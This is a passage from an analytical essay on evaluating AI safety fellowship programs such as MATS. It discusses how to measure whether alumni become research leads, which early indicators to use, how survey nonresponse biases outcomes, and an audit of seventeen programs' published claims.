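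A survey MATS ran in the third quarter of 2025 shows how hard it can be to separate such changes from censoring. Nine of the ten respondents from the fourth cohort (summer 2023) had received funding since the program, compared with 7 of 33 from the eighth cohort and its extension. The older alumni had had two more years to find money, but they may also have needed it more. In 2024 scholars had to secure independent funding to enter the extension, whereas MATS now advertises the extension as funded. The survey was voluntary, and MATS counted missing answers as no funding.

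Evaluators can compare cohorts at the same age, such as by counting the leads each produced in its first year. With two leads per cohort, this would reveal only very large differences. It makes sense to publish a separate curve for each cohort next to the pooled one, and to start a new series after a major change in admissions.

Leaving unreachable alumni out of the calculation makes the program look better, because people who have left AI safety and stopped answering emails are less likely to become leads than people who reply. Michelson instead kept all unfunded researchers in the data until the end of 2020, including any who had left research. Evaluators can do this when grant records are public, and the resulting error doesn't favor the program.

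### Creating leads or bringing them forward

Some alumni would have become leads without the program, but later. Kidd described the main goal of MATS as getting talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, rather than being the only reason anyone gets hired. If he is right about the goal, an evaluation that counts only people who would never have become leads without MATS misses most of what the program is for.

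The two founders from winter 2022–23 illustrate the difference. Hobbhahn says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". Hoogland thought something like Timaeus's agenda would probably have emerged anyway, but that MATS sped up its development by more than a year. Both claims are founders' opinions about their own histories, but they need different evidence.

In a 2024 survey, MATS asked alumni of its first four cohorts whether it had sped up their work. Seventy-two people (46%) responded; 10% said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. The questions didn't always separate speeding something up from creating it. One respondent, who had organised two conferences, reported that the conferences probably wouldn't have happened without MATS, that MATS had sped them up by less than six months, and that it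 had sped them up by more than six months.

To measure acceleration, an evaluator needs two curves, one for the admitted group and one for what would have happened without the program. The second curve has to come from a comparison group, such as applicants who narrowly missed admission. The table follows the oldest cohort above for another year and gives the total number of people who have become leads, with two invented versions of the second curve:

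| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the program | 2 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Without it, if it only speeds people up | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Without it, if it also creates leads | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

After three years, the program has three additional leads in both versions. It becomes clear only in year four whether those three people would have become leads without the program. A three-year study can therefore show that a program produced more leads by that date, but not that any of them would never have become leads otherwise.

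The time gained is the area between the curves with and without the program. Suppose each lead in the table becomes one at the end of a year and remains one. By the end of year four, the 40 alumni have spent a combined 15 years as leads, compared with 7 without the program. The gain is 8 years, or about ten weeks per person admitted. If the program only helps people become leads sooner, the gain stays at 8 years however long the study continues. If it also creates three leads, the gain reaches 11 years by the end of year five and grows by three years every year after that.

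Medical statisticians calculate the same quantity from Kaplan-Meier curves. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, describe the area under a survival curve up to a chosen date as the average survival time up to that date. According to *A Comparison of Statistical Methods for Time‐To‐Event Analyses in Randomized Controlled Trials*, the difference in area between two groups is the average time gained. For leads, a shorter wait is better, so a decrease is an improvement. In the example, the average wait falls from 3.825 years to 3.625, with each wait capped at four years.

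Evaluators can miss that a program sped people up if they look only at those who succeeded. The US National Institutes of Health created the K99 award partly to make scientists independent sooner. *Evaluation of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) Pathway to Independence Award (K99/R00)* found that 89.8% of award holders later applied for a major grant, compared with 55.9% of applicants whom reviewers had scored but who were not funded. The median time from PhD to first application was eight years in both groups, so the evaluators concluded that the award had not sped people up.

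But those medians leave out everyone who never applied. Of the award holders, 89.8% eventually applied, compared with 55.9% of the other group. Half of those people had done so by year eight, which is about 45% of all award holders and 28% of the other group. Some of that gap must be a selection effect, because reviewers gave the awards to the applicants they thought strongest. Even so, equal medians are poor evidence that the award didn't save anyone time.

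### The argument from short timelines

Many people in AI safety expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, within years. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd gave 2033 as a reasonable median estimate for when AGI arrives and put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 20%. He said people should worry most about the earlier scenarios because they leave less time for research and policy.

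He used short timelines to argue against an experiment that would admit some strong applicants at random. He thought that every cohort counts, that slightly weaker fellows could waste the best mentors' time, and that even 6 to 18 months was a long time to wait for results. Others have argued more broadly that programs at this stage should spend their effort on improving rather than on measuring whether they work.

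Thomas-Walters replied that urgency is a reason to study past cohorts, which wouldn't require anyone to admit applicants at random, give a mentor an unwanted fellow or make any cohort worse. This seems right. MATS's first fellows started in late 2021, and the winter 2022–23 cohort finished more than three years ago. Evaluators could reconstruct those careers now, so a long follow-up doesn't have to delay the results.

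Past cohorts can't show how well the current program works, especially after the changes in admissions. To judge the current program, funders will need early signs from recent fellows, and older cohorts can help establish which signs to trust. New cohorts are still worth following because, on Kidd's January figures, there is an 80% chance that AGI won't have arrived by the end of 2028, when all the 2025 cohorts will have three years of follow-up.

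If timelines are short, a person who starts leading research in 2027 may be far more useful than one who starts in 2032, even if neither would have done so without the program. A funder who thinks that work after 2030 will come too late can leave later years out of the time-gained calculation.

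## Choosing early signs of research leadership

To assess recent cohorts, funders need early signs, called leading indicators. An evaluator can observe these within months and hopes they will predict who later leads research. Candidates include mentors' ratings, first papers and follow-on grants. Their value depends on how often they are wrong and how few participants become research leads.

### How often a good sign is wrong

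Suppose that 5% of a group will become independent leads. An early sign picks out 60% of those future leads, but it also wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. For 1,000 people, the results look like this:

| | Become leads | Don't become leads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the sign | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| Lack the sign | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| **Total** | **50** | **950** | **1,000** |

Of the 125 people with the sign, only 30 (24%) become leads. The sign is still informative, because people who have it are about ten times as likely to become leads as people who lack it. But a program that announced 125 "emerging research leaders" would be wrong about 95 of them and would miss 20 others who become leads.

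There are so many false flags because people who won't become leads outnumber future leads by 19 to 1. In a group with a higher share of future leads, more of the sign's flags would be right. In the invented cohort of 40, where ten people became leads, it would flag six of the ten and three of the other 30, so two thirds of its flags would be right. A sign that works well at a very selective program may therefore work poorly at one that admits almost anybody.

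A funder doesn't always need to know which individuals will lead. If the two error rates are known, the total can be corrected:

share of leads = (share with the sign − 0.10) ÷ (0.60 − 0.10)

In the cohort of 40, nine people (22.5%) have the sign, and the formula gives the correct answer, (0.225 − 0.10) ÷ 0.50 = 25%. A sign that is unreliable for individuals can therefore still give an accurate total, as long as its error rates stay the same. Those rates may change, especially once programs know which sign a funder is counting.

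### Seven candidate signs

The table starts with signs that programs largely control and ends with those that outsiders decide.

| Sign | How to record it | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|
| High mentor rating | Two people who worked with the fellow answer the same written questions separately | Mentors inflate scores for fellows they want to place in jobs |
| Good research taste | Fellows compare research proposals, and graders don't see their names | Fellows get coaching or AI help, or guess what the graders believe |
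| Self-chosen project | The evaluator compares the fellow's dated proposal with a list of ideas that the mentor wrote before the program | The mentor suggests an idea in conversation and lets the fellow write it up |
| Supervising others | The people supervised confirm who set their work and how often they met | The program assigns every fellow an intern |
| First-author paper | The evaluator checks the author order and the statement of who did what | Mentors give up first place, or fellows split one result into several papers |
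| Follow-on grant | The funder supplies the proposal, date and amount | The program funds its own alumni, or its staff write the proposals |
| Unprompted use of ideas | Researchers with no link to the fellow or the program build on the work and explain what they took from it | Friends cite one another |

Unprompted use is probably the hardest of these signs to fake, but it is also the slowest to appear. After a year, most fellows would have none, including many who will eventually lead. It could still be a fairly good way to identify a few future leads. If it caught only 20% of them but wrongly flagged just 1% of everyone else, about half the people flagged in the group of 1,000 would become leads.

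Some of the other signs overlap with the definition of a lead. A grant for six months of work on an alumnus's own proposal already meets the resources condition in the test above, and a self-chosen project meets most of the direction condition. These signs are still worth considering, but the overlap will account for part of their correlation with later leadership, so a high correlation would be weaker evidence of their predictive value than it seems.

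Whether a fellow chose their own project is also weak evidence unless evaluators know how much choice the mentor allowed. Fellows in the MATS cybersecurity group described earlier couldn't choose their direction, so the lack of a self-chosen project isn't evidence about their ability. Evaluators should compare fellows only with others who had the same freedom. Even then, fellows have a reason to pick a project that will produce a paper in three months, and someone who spends that time thinking about a hard question may finish with no visible output.

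### What mentors' ratings measure

The most detailed data on early signs come from MATS (2026), an unsigned website, separate from the program's main one, with 31 analyses of MATS admissions. It is dated 10 May 2026 and covers applications, mentors' ratings, publications and an alumni survey. The author writes in the first person, used anonymised internal records and wanted to improve admissions for autumn 2026, so the site is best read as an internal working paper. It also has some inconsistencies, such as giving the sample for one of the calculations below as 57 fellows on one page and 37 on another.

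MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tests how well application information, such as education and reviewers' scores, predicted mentors' ratings of fellows. Mentors rated domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety, and "mission alignment", and the four ratings were averaged. The usual measure of how well the application features predict ratings is R², the share of the variation in ratings that they account for.

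| Cohort | Fellows | R² | R² expected from random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 57 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Eighth | 67 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Ninth | 55 | 0.26 | 0.17 |

The site's summary gives the share as "at most ~25%", which contradicts its own figure of 0.34. But all three figures are probably too high, because a model with many features and few people will fit some of the noise. With *k* features and *n* people, random numbers produce an average R² of *k* ÷ (*n* − 1). The last column shows this average, using the five features that the page appears to list for the seventh cohort and the nine for the others. The standard adjustment reduces the three results to roughly 0, 0.23 and 0.12. A ceiling of 25% may therefore be about right, although the page's evidence doesn't support it.

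According to MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, a randomly chosen accepted applicant had a higher coding test score than a randomly chosen rejected one 70 to 78% of the time, depending on the cohort. But among admitted fellows, scores had almost no relationship with mentors' ratings. The rank correlations were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly and 0 that they were unrelated.

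The author calls this significant evidence against using the test to score applicants, but it is weaker than that because mentors rated only people who got in. Suppose a program admits some people for their coding and others for their ideas. Anyone who got in with a poor coding score probably had unusually good ideas, and may earn high ratings because of them. Scores and ratings could then be unrelated among fellows even if coding skill helps everybody, and the test could still be keeping out people who would have struggled. The site notes this problem with a different test, which 87 applicants took after passing several earlier selection stages.

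The four ratings also overlap heavily. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* reports that a single general factor explains 60 to 69% of the variation in each of four cohorts, compared with about 25% if the scores were unrelated. MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which mentors who think well of a fellow rate that fellow higher on everything. Some fellows may also be better at everything. When one mentor gives all four scores, nobody can tell these explanations apart, which is a good reason to have a second rater.

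None of the four scores measures leadership, because a fellow could get full marks without ever choosing a research question. Even if a funder could predict the ratings perfectly, they would learn only which fellows impressed their mentors. Someone would still have to check how many of those fellows went on to lead research.

Mentors' ratings are also a poor way to compare cohorts, because mentors who get used to stronger fellows may start to expect more of them. Someone writing for MATS in the discussion *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* claimed that measures of technical ability, including mentors' ratings, had consistently increased. The selection analysis found average ratings of 7.2 to 7.5 out of 10 in every cohort from the sixth to the ninth, so the claim may rest on earlier cohorts. Flat ratings wouldn't prove that later cohorts were no stronger. MATS became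 much more selective over time, accepting 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025.

Programs could improve their early signs by asking mentors for predictions that can be checked later. In the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, mentors judged that 77% of the scholars they evaluated could achieve a paper at a top conference, and an evaluator can later count the papers. To predict leadership, mentors could estimate the probability that a fellow will pass the full test for an independent lead within three years. After a few cohorts, evaluators would know which mentors' estimates to take seriously.

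MATS also has reviewers score a research plan that each fellow writes, which seems closer to measuring leadership than a rating of execution does. But MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports that these scores had correlations of only 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 with mentors' ratings in three successive cohorts. Their correlations with later publications were all between −0.04 and 0.08. The scores may be mostly noise, or they may capture an ability to plan research that mentors' ratings and publication counts don't, in which case they could be a better early sign of leadership than either. We can't tell which until some of those fellows have had time to become leads.

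### Testing research taste

Research taste, the ability to tell which questions are worth pursuing, is an obvious thing to test in a future lead. MATS tested it in summer 2026, and its *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers 393 applicants who assessed a hypothetical research direction. Mentors later ranked 47% of those in the top grade as candidates they might take, compared with 12% of those in the bottom grade.

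These rankings show whom mentors wanted, but nobody yet knows how those applicants performed. The mentors also appear to have seen the test results, because they passed over most applicants whom the graders had marked as cheating. If so, the test may have predicted the mentors' choices partly because its results influenced those choices.

Experienced researchers don't agree much about taste either. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 AI-written research proposals. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a second researcher shared that preference 53% of the time, barely more often than chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement with researchers outside the pair was 49% after the discussion, and reached 68% only for preferences that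 the first researcher held with strong confidence.

One model wrote all the proposals, so they may have been unusually hard to tell apart. A panel might agree more about work by people of very different ability. Still, a test of research taste with a single grader will partly measure whether applicants share that grader's views. A fairer test would use only comparisons on which several graders, judging independently, confidently agree.

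That fix also removes the questions on which an original thinker might be right and the graders wrong. For example, MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that applicants for summer 2026 ranked AI risks and received a score for how well their ranking matched a reference ranking. This may sensibly screen out people who know nothing about the field, but it would also penalise anyone with the radically different view of the problem that Refine was looking for. To find such people, graders could score the quality of an applicant's reasons separately from the answer.

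### One researcher's ratings of 60 juniors

First impressions may be even less reliable. In an appendix to LawrenceC's *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023), an anonymous senior researcher listed people who were junior or new to the field when they met. The researcher estimated how promising each person had seemed at the time, then looked up what the person had done since and gave a current rating. Sixty of the people listed had been juniors who already cared about AI safety.

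The average change in rating was 0.05 on a ten-point scale, so the researcher hadn't been too generous or too harsh overall. But the standard deviation was 1.37, so changes of more than a point were common, and most ratings fell between 5 and 8. The two people with the highest current ratings had originally seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". A program that had admitted only the people this researcher first rated highest might have turned away both.

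These numbers are only a rough guide, because the researcher reconstructed the original ratings from memory, knowing how the careers had turned out, and warned against taking the results too seriously. Hindsight probably made the two sets of ratings more alike, so real first impressions could be less accurate. But a mentor who works with someone for three months learns much more than one meeting can reveal. Even so, Beth Barnes, who led the evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center, commented on the same post that people's performance in extended work trials seemed to depend heavily on how much attention she had given them. She also thought that what matters is how fast someone improves, which is harder to assess than current skill.

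Barnes is herself an example of what early signs can miss. She got no interviews for internships at large technology companies, and two managers who could have kept working with her chose not to. LawrenceC collected stories like this to encourage people whom programs had rejected, so the stories can't show how often rejection is a mistake. But they are a reason to track people who lack an early sign, because otherwise nobody will find out how many future leads the sign missed.

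### Papers and code when AI does the work

A first-author paper used to show that someone could design experiments, get the code to run and write up the results. If AI agents did much of that work, the paper shows less about its author. In the example with 1,000 people, AI help could let more people who won't become leads produce a respectable paper. If the share of them with the sign rose from 10% to 20%, only 14% of all people with the sign would become leads, down from 24%, even though the future leads were as good as before.

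Applicants who misuse AI can already score well on written tests. Graders of MATS's taste test marked 24 applicants as having misused AI. Those applicants averaged 64.2, almost the same as the top grade's average of 64.4 and well above the next grade's 53.2. Applicants who used AI without getting caught presumably did well too.

A polished application essay is now weak evidence of how well its author thinks. The instructions for MATS's *Winter 2026* program told applicants not to use language models for any part of the application unless a particular test or form allowed it. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that in the next round, a commercial detector classified at least one answer as AI-generated for 37% of the 2,104 applicants it checked. The detector can be wrong, particularly about people who write in a second language and use AI to edit their English,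 but essays are weak evidence even if a fair number of these results are false alarms.

Publication records have been a more reliable sign so far. MATS found that in its eighth and ninth cohorts, reviewers' scores for applicants' past publications were the strongest single predictor of whether fellows published after the program. But those cohorts were small, and many of the earlier papers were probably written when AI agents could do much less of the work. Past papers may also predict future papers without predicting leadership. In American medical research, Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues found that applicant data, even including publications during the PhD, didn't predict whether graduates ended up in research-oriented workplaces.

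There is some evidence that AI systems find it harder to choose between research ideas than to write them up. When Baig and colleagues tested AI models on 92 pairs of proposals with a clear favourite, the best model agreed with the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other experts. Most models did no better than chance. The test measured agreement with people rather than whether the research would have succeeded, and AI systems may soon close the gap. For now, the result is a reason to record the decisions behind a paper as well as the paper itself.

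Fellows could keep a dated log of the questions they considered, the experiments they abandoned and their reasons. An evaluator could pick one decision and discuss it with the fellow in person. An AI system could easily invent a log, but fellows would find it harder to defend a decision in conversation if they hadn't made it themselves.

Future leads will probably direct AI agents every day, so a test that bans AI could reward skills they no longer need. Giving all candidates the same tools and budget, and questioning them afterwards, would be closer to the job. Banning AI makes sense when the purpose is to find out what a person understands.

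### When a sign can stand in for the outcome

Even an early sign that predicts leadership very well can't show on its own that a program creates leads, because selection effects distort early signs as well as final counts.

What a funder needs is an early estimate of the program's effect. The economist Susan Athey and her co-authors developed a method for this called the surrogate index. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which describes how companies use such methods, defines the index as a prediction of a long-run outcome from short-term measures and background characteristics. For leads, it would work like this:

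1. In older cohorts, estimate how likely people with a given background and given early signs were to become leads.
2. Apply those probabilities to recent fellows and to a comparable group who didn't attend.
3. Take the difference between the two averages as the estimated effect.

In symbols, with *S* for the early signs, *X* for background and *Y* for becoming a lead:

μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X] in the older cohorts

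effect = E[μ(S, X)] for fellows − E[μ(S, X)] for the comparison group

Here E means an average, and the vertical bar means "among people with".

Suppose the early sign is an outside grant for the person's own proposal within a year. In the older cohorts, 40% of people with such a grant became leads within three years, compared with 5% of people without one. Among 40 recent fellows, 20 have a grant, compared with 12 of 40 similar people outside the program. The index predicts (20 × 0.40) + (20 × 0.05) = 9 leads in the program and (12 × 0.40) + (28 × 0.05) = 6.2 outside it. The program's estimated effect would be 2.8 additional leads, and this estimate would be available two years before the actual leads could be counted.

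*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind the calculation. One is that the two groups are comparable once the evaluator accounts for recorded background. Meeting this assumption is the hardest part of any evaluation, whether it uses early signs or final outcomes.

Another assumption is *surrogacy*, which means that once an evaluator knows someone's early signs and background, knowing whether they attended the program should not change the prediction of whether they become a lead. A program could break this assumption by paying for the grants itself. All 40 fellows would then have a grant, and the index would predict 16 leads, although the program had only handed out money. A count of early grants could also underestimate a program's effect, because it would miss the benefit of contacts who helped fellows start organisations three years later.

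The last assumption, *comparability*, is that a sign predicts the same thing now as it did in the older cohorts. This is likely to be false for paper counts if AI has made papers easier to produce, and it could be false for grants if they have become harder to win.

An early sign can also mislead when something unrecorded causes both the sign and the outcome. Ambitious people, for example, may be more likely to apply for grants and more likely to lead research with or without them. In that case, an unambitious fellow who won a grant after being persuaded to apply would still have less than a 40% chance of leading research. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), ignoring such hidden causes makes estimates of long-term effects too high. The short-term and long-term effects can even be opposite, which statisticians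 call the surrogate paradox. For example, pushing every fellow to publish quickly might raise paper counts but leave fellows less time to find their own questions.

The method can work well when its assumptions hold. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared estimates from a surrogate index with a company's actual revenue over 18 months. After the first month of data, the two were indistinguishable. But when the researchers chose whom to target based directly on revenue from the first one to six months, they did no detectably better than the company's existing policy. How they converted the early data into a prediction therefore mattered. A program that reports how many fellows have published has not used that number to predict research leadership.

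Leadership is a harder outcome to work with than revenue because it is rare and takes years to appear. A simple way to predict the number of leads is to multiply an early count by a conversion factor. Practitioners call this an autosurrogate. If older cohorts had twice as many leads after three years as after 18 months, an evaluator could double a new cohort's 18-month count. This avoids arguments about what a paper or a rating means. But it would exaggerate the effect of a program that mainly helps people become leads sooner, because the comparison group would be catching up during the second 18 months.

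These methods all require early signs that have been checked against actual leads, and a single cohort is too small for that check. If a cohort produced ten leads and a sign had identified six of them, the estimated share of leads it identifies would be 60%, with a 95% interval from about 26% to 88%. With 100 leads, the interval would narrow to about 50% to 70%. Even if a quarter of alumni became leads, finding 100 of them would take 400 alumni, or nearly two thirds of all MATS alumni to date. Smaller programs would have to pool their alumni and apply the same definition of a lead to all of them.

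## Collecting and checking alumni outcomes

Pooling alumni from several programs only helps if each program knows what became of its own. Programs usually survey their alumni and report percentages of the replies. But people whose careers went well have more reason to answer, and those who left the field may never see the email. An evaluator can avoid much of this problem by starting from the admissions list.

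### Building the record

The list should include everyone the program admitted, even people who dropped out. Each person gets one row, which records the date of the admission decision and whether they already met the test for an independent lead on that day. Someone who attended twice still gets one row, dated from the first admission.

The evaluator then sets the dates for assessing each person's status, such as 18 months and three years after admission, and a deadline for new information. A correction to MATS's 2024 alumni survey shows how much these choices can matter. MATS first reported that 7% of respondents, or five out of 72, worked on AI capabilities (making AI systems more powerful). Two of the five had not finished the program in the period the survey covered, and two more had answered after the data cutoff. The corrected figure was one person, or 1.4%. MATS noted that adding back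 the two late replies would give 4.1%, but that this would be misleading because other alumni had also replied late.

The next step is to search public records, such as staff pages, LinkedIn profiles, grant lists and conference proceedings. MATS told a reader of the same report that the survey's data on employers were incomplete but that the information was usually public, so it was looking up each alumnus separately. Coders should search equally hard for every alumnus, or the program's favourites will look more successful because staff know where to look for them. Coders also need to save dated copies, because a profile that lists somebody as a research lead in October doesn't show what they were doing in April.

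Some parts of the test for a lead are easier to check in public records than others. Grants and senior authorships are often visible, but job titles rarely show who can change the research question. A survey can fill those gaps with narrow questions, such as who proposed the project, who could stop it and who pays for it. If the survey instead asked alumni whether they lead research, each would have to choose a definition.

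A search can miss people who are leads, since a team lead at an AI company may have no public proposal and few papers. Evaluators can estimate how often this happens by comparing search and survey results for people covered by both. If the survey identifies ten leads and the search found only eight of them, the search probably also misses about a fifth of the leads who didn't answer the survey, and perhaps more if people who ignore surveys also tend to have less information about them online.

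Programs need a legal basis for using applicants' data to study careers. Thomas-Walters, in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), points out that organisers collected application scores for a different purpose, which was to select people. She recommends that programs either ask past applicants for consent or document why the research is legitimate without it, and that they analyse the data under pseudonyms. Future applicants could consent by ticking a box.

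Finally, the evaluator publishes how many people the program admitted, how many outcomes were found in public records, how many came from the survey and how many remain unknown. The consulting firm EY (2026) offers a model in its study of alumni of the University of Waterloo in Canada. Of 255,034 graduates, 115,023 had a registered email address and received an invitation. More than 5,300 answered, or 4.6% of those invited, and the analysis used 4,722 responses. Because the study reports every stage, readers can calculate that its results rest on less than 2% of graduates.

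EY also weighted the responses to make them more representative. Weighting can correct for having too many engineers among the respondents, because the university knows how many engineers it taught. But if engineers with good careers are more likely to respond than other engineers, weighting can't correct that bias, because nobody has recorded the careers of those who didn't respond.

### What missing answers can hide

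Suppose a program has 100 alumni. Forty-six answer a survey, and 37 of those say they work in AI safety. The program could advertise that 80% of respondents work in the field (37 ÷ 46). But based on the survey alone, the true share of alumni could be anywhere from 37%, if none of the 54 others work in the field, to 91%, if all of them do.

In general, with a response rate *r* and a share *p* of respondents who say yes:

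lowest possible share = *rp*

highest possible share = *rp* + (1 − *r*)

Economists call these Manski bounds, after Charles Manski. The gap between them is 1 − *r*, the share of people who didn't answer. At a 46% response rate, the gap is 54 percentage points whether a program surveys 100 alumni or 10,000.

The invented numbers are close to real ones. In 2024, 72 alumni answered a MATS survey, 46% of the roughly 157 from its first four programs. Of those 72, 78% (about 56 people) were working on alignment in a job, in an internship or independently. The true share for all 157 was therefore between 36% and 90%, depending on how many nonrespondents were too.

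MATS's follow-up of its 2024 research extension reached 18 of 36 scholars. MATS reported that 61% "of scholars" were working full time on AI safety, but this was 11 of the 18 who answered. Among all 36, the share could have been anything from 31% to 81%. Three respondents, reported as 17%, were without work, and the share among all 36 could have been anything from 8% to 58%. MATS warned that the sample was small and treated the three cases as a partial failure of its career support.

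The extremes are unlikely, and an evaluator can narrow the range by assuming that people who ignored the survey are no more likely than respondents to work in AI safety. This lowers the upper limit in the invented example from 91% to 80%. The assumption seems reasonable for employment but is riskier for leadership, because founders may be too busy to answer surveys.

Evaluators could narrow the range by picking 18 of the 54 silent alumni at random and pursuing them by phone, through former mentors and with payment. A commenter on Thomas-Walters's audit suggested paying rejected applicants $50 each to complete a survey, and the same offer might work for alumni. If all 18 answer and six work in AI safety, the estimate for the silent group is one third of 54, or 18 people. Adding the 37 respondents who work in AI safety gives 55 out of 100. The usual 95% interval around that estimate runs from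 roughly 45% to 65%, compared with 37% to 91% without the follow-up. The sample has to be random, because if staff pick the 18 people they still have contact with, they will reproduce the original problem.

Missing answers are an even bigger problem when the outcome is rare. If five of the 46 respondents were independent leads, the share among all 100 alumni could be anywhere from 5% to 59%. If public records and the survey together showed whether 90 of the alumni were independent leads, and seven were, the range would be 7% to 17%, which is narrow enough for a funder to use.

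Another common practice is to count a blank answer as a no, as MATS did when analysing its 2025 alumni survey. This is a cautious way to treat people who skipped a question, but it doesn't account for people who never opened the survey, so the result can still be far too favourable.

### The audit of 17 programs

Thomas-Walters, who was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programs, studied how 17 of them evaluate themselves: MATS, ARENA, LASR Labs, PIBBSS, SPAR, Pathfinder, the Global Challenges Project, Kairos, BlueDot Impact, AI Safety Camp, Apart Research, the Talos Fellowship, Astra, the Anthropic Fellows program, MARS, ERA Cambridge and the Horizon Fellowship. She used AI to find and extract published claims, then checked every figure against the live page.

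| What the program has published | Programs, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind, including follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its outcome claims | 2 |
| A fully loaded cost per outcome | 1 |
| Outcome measures fixed before a cohort began | 0 |
| Caveats about the method next to the headline figure | 2 |

Programs that mentioned a counterfactual had only asked participants for their opinion. But according to Thomas-Walters, every program on the list rejects most applicants, scores all applicants numerically and keeps their contact details, so each could already have followed up with the people it rejected.

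Her method is good at catching wrong figures but less good at finding documents that the AI search missed, so the zeros are the counts most likely to be wrong. The most important zero does look correct, because when Kidd replied, he defended the program's effect on careers with results from its alumni survey and did not offer a comparison group. The counts also cover only what is public, so a program may have a careful internal study and still score zero.

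ML4Good, which trains people in AI safety and was not in the audit, had written an impact assessment for a funding application and kept it private. A staff member commented that the audit had nudged the organisation into publishing it. According to the comment, the document includes the survey's response rate, an attempt to extrapolate to people who didn't respond, a fully loaded cost per outcome, and caveats beside the headline figure. ML4Good had set its outcome measures before the alumni survey, but not before the cohorts ran. It had no comparison group and said it would aim for one with its next cohort.

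That is more than most of the audited programs publish. Staff who stay in touch with alumni already know roughly how they are doing, so hindsight can still influence measures chosen before a survey. Extrapolating to people who didn't answer also requires an assumption about them, so readers need the bounds as well as the extrapolated figure. But this case suggests that programs could close some of the gaps the audit found with little effort, since the work already existed.

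Thomas-Walters also argued that the programs with the most money share the fewest details. AI Safety Camp runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year and is the only one of the 17 that commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full, including its least flattering estimate. BlueDot Impact has raised $35 million and advertises that 25% of its graduates reach "impactful roles" within six months. It doesn't define "impactful roles", give the number of graduates or explain its method.

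Kidd thought that AI Safety Camp had commissioned the assessment because its fundraising was going badly, and that richer organisations had little reason to do the same. He added that MATS has the most money and tries to share a lot of data, and Thomas-Walters called MATS one of the most transparent programs in the audit. Only one or two programs met most of the standards, so the audit can't show whether money and openness are related. Kidd's explanation is hardly reassuring for donors, because it implies that programs stop commissioning outside checks once they can raise money without them.

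He made a stronger point when he wrote that the funder Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed investigations of MATS's impact and never published them. A commenter replied that deciding which grants are best is different from measuring what a program caused. Another wanted funders to publish their internal analyses of grants above $10 million, even if rough. Until the MATS investigations are published, outsiders can't tell whether they included a comparison group.

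Thomas-Walters conceded that most organisers have no training in evaluation and no spare time, and said she wasn't criticising any individual program. Lack of training and time is a much better excuse for having no comparison group than for not reporting a response rate, which takes one division to calculate and one sentence to report.

None of the five counts measures leadership. Thomas-Walters proposed full-time work on AI safety as the main outcome and publication as the second, because outsiders can observe both. A program could meet all five of her standards without knowing how many of its alumni choose their own research topics.

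### What the published figures count

The audit found some of the most impressive figures in recruitment posts and donation appeals rather than in evaluations. LASR Labs tells applicants that 90% of its alumni "have gone on to work" in AI safety or security. That wording would include someone who took a six-month contract and then left the field. The Talos Fellowship's appeal to donors does give the numbers behind its 70% figure (58 of 83 alumni). Neither organisation has published an impact report. Several programs also gave different figures for the same outcome in different places, which Thomas-Walters attributed to old numbers staying online after an update.

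MATS's claims need the same care. The figures of 80% in the field and 10% co-founders, mentioned earlier, come from its announcement for the summer 2026 program. Here they are with MATS's later figure and BlueDot's:

| Figure | People it covers | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, about 80% | "Alumni", with no cutoff date | Employment |
| MATS, around 10% | "Alumni", with no cutoff date; in 2025, only those who graduated before that year | Co-founding a start-up |
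| MATS, 75% | Alumni from before 2026 | Employment |
| BlueDot, 25% | Graduates, within six months | Undefined "impactful roles" |

In the announcement, MATS also gives a total of 446 fellows. Ten percent of 446 would be about 45 co-founders, but the total probably includes people who had not yet finished the extension, and the 2025 version of the claim left out recent graduates. Without knowing the cutoff, readers can't convert the percentage into a number of people. Even 45 co-founders could mean fewer than 45 organisations, because several alumni may have started one together.

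The drop from 80% to 75% is equally hard to interpret. More alumni may have left the field, or the newer figure may include cohorts that are finding it harder to get jobs. The wording also changed, from working "directly in AI safety/security" to working in alignment, transparency and security. With a list of names and a dated status for each, readers could quickly work out why the figure fell.

Only the founders' figure comes near to leadership, and a coder would still have to apply the three-part test to each founder.

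MATS's 2025 alumni survey has more detail but covers fewer people. It received 123 responses, and the analysis uses the 106 from alumni of the fourth and later cohorts, for whom MATS had application data. The page doesn't include a response rate. If the survey went to all 446 fellows MATS counted soon afterwards, about 28% responded. The page includes a warning that the sample leaned heavily towards engaged and successful alumni.

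The results are also inconsistent. The summary gives the share of respondents working at AI safety organisations as "50–80%+" across cohorts, but in the table every cohort is between 83% and 100%. The combined total is about 101 of 106 people, or 95%, well above the 75% to 80% that MATS advertises for alumni in general. Respondents may have been more successful than other alumni, or someone may have coded their employers wrongly. The 95% shouldn't be used in an evaluation until someone has checked it against the original answers.

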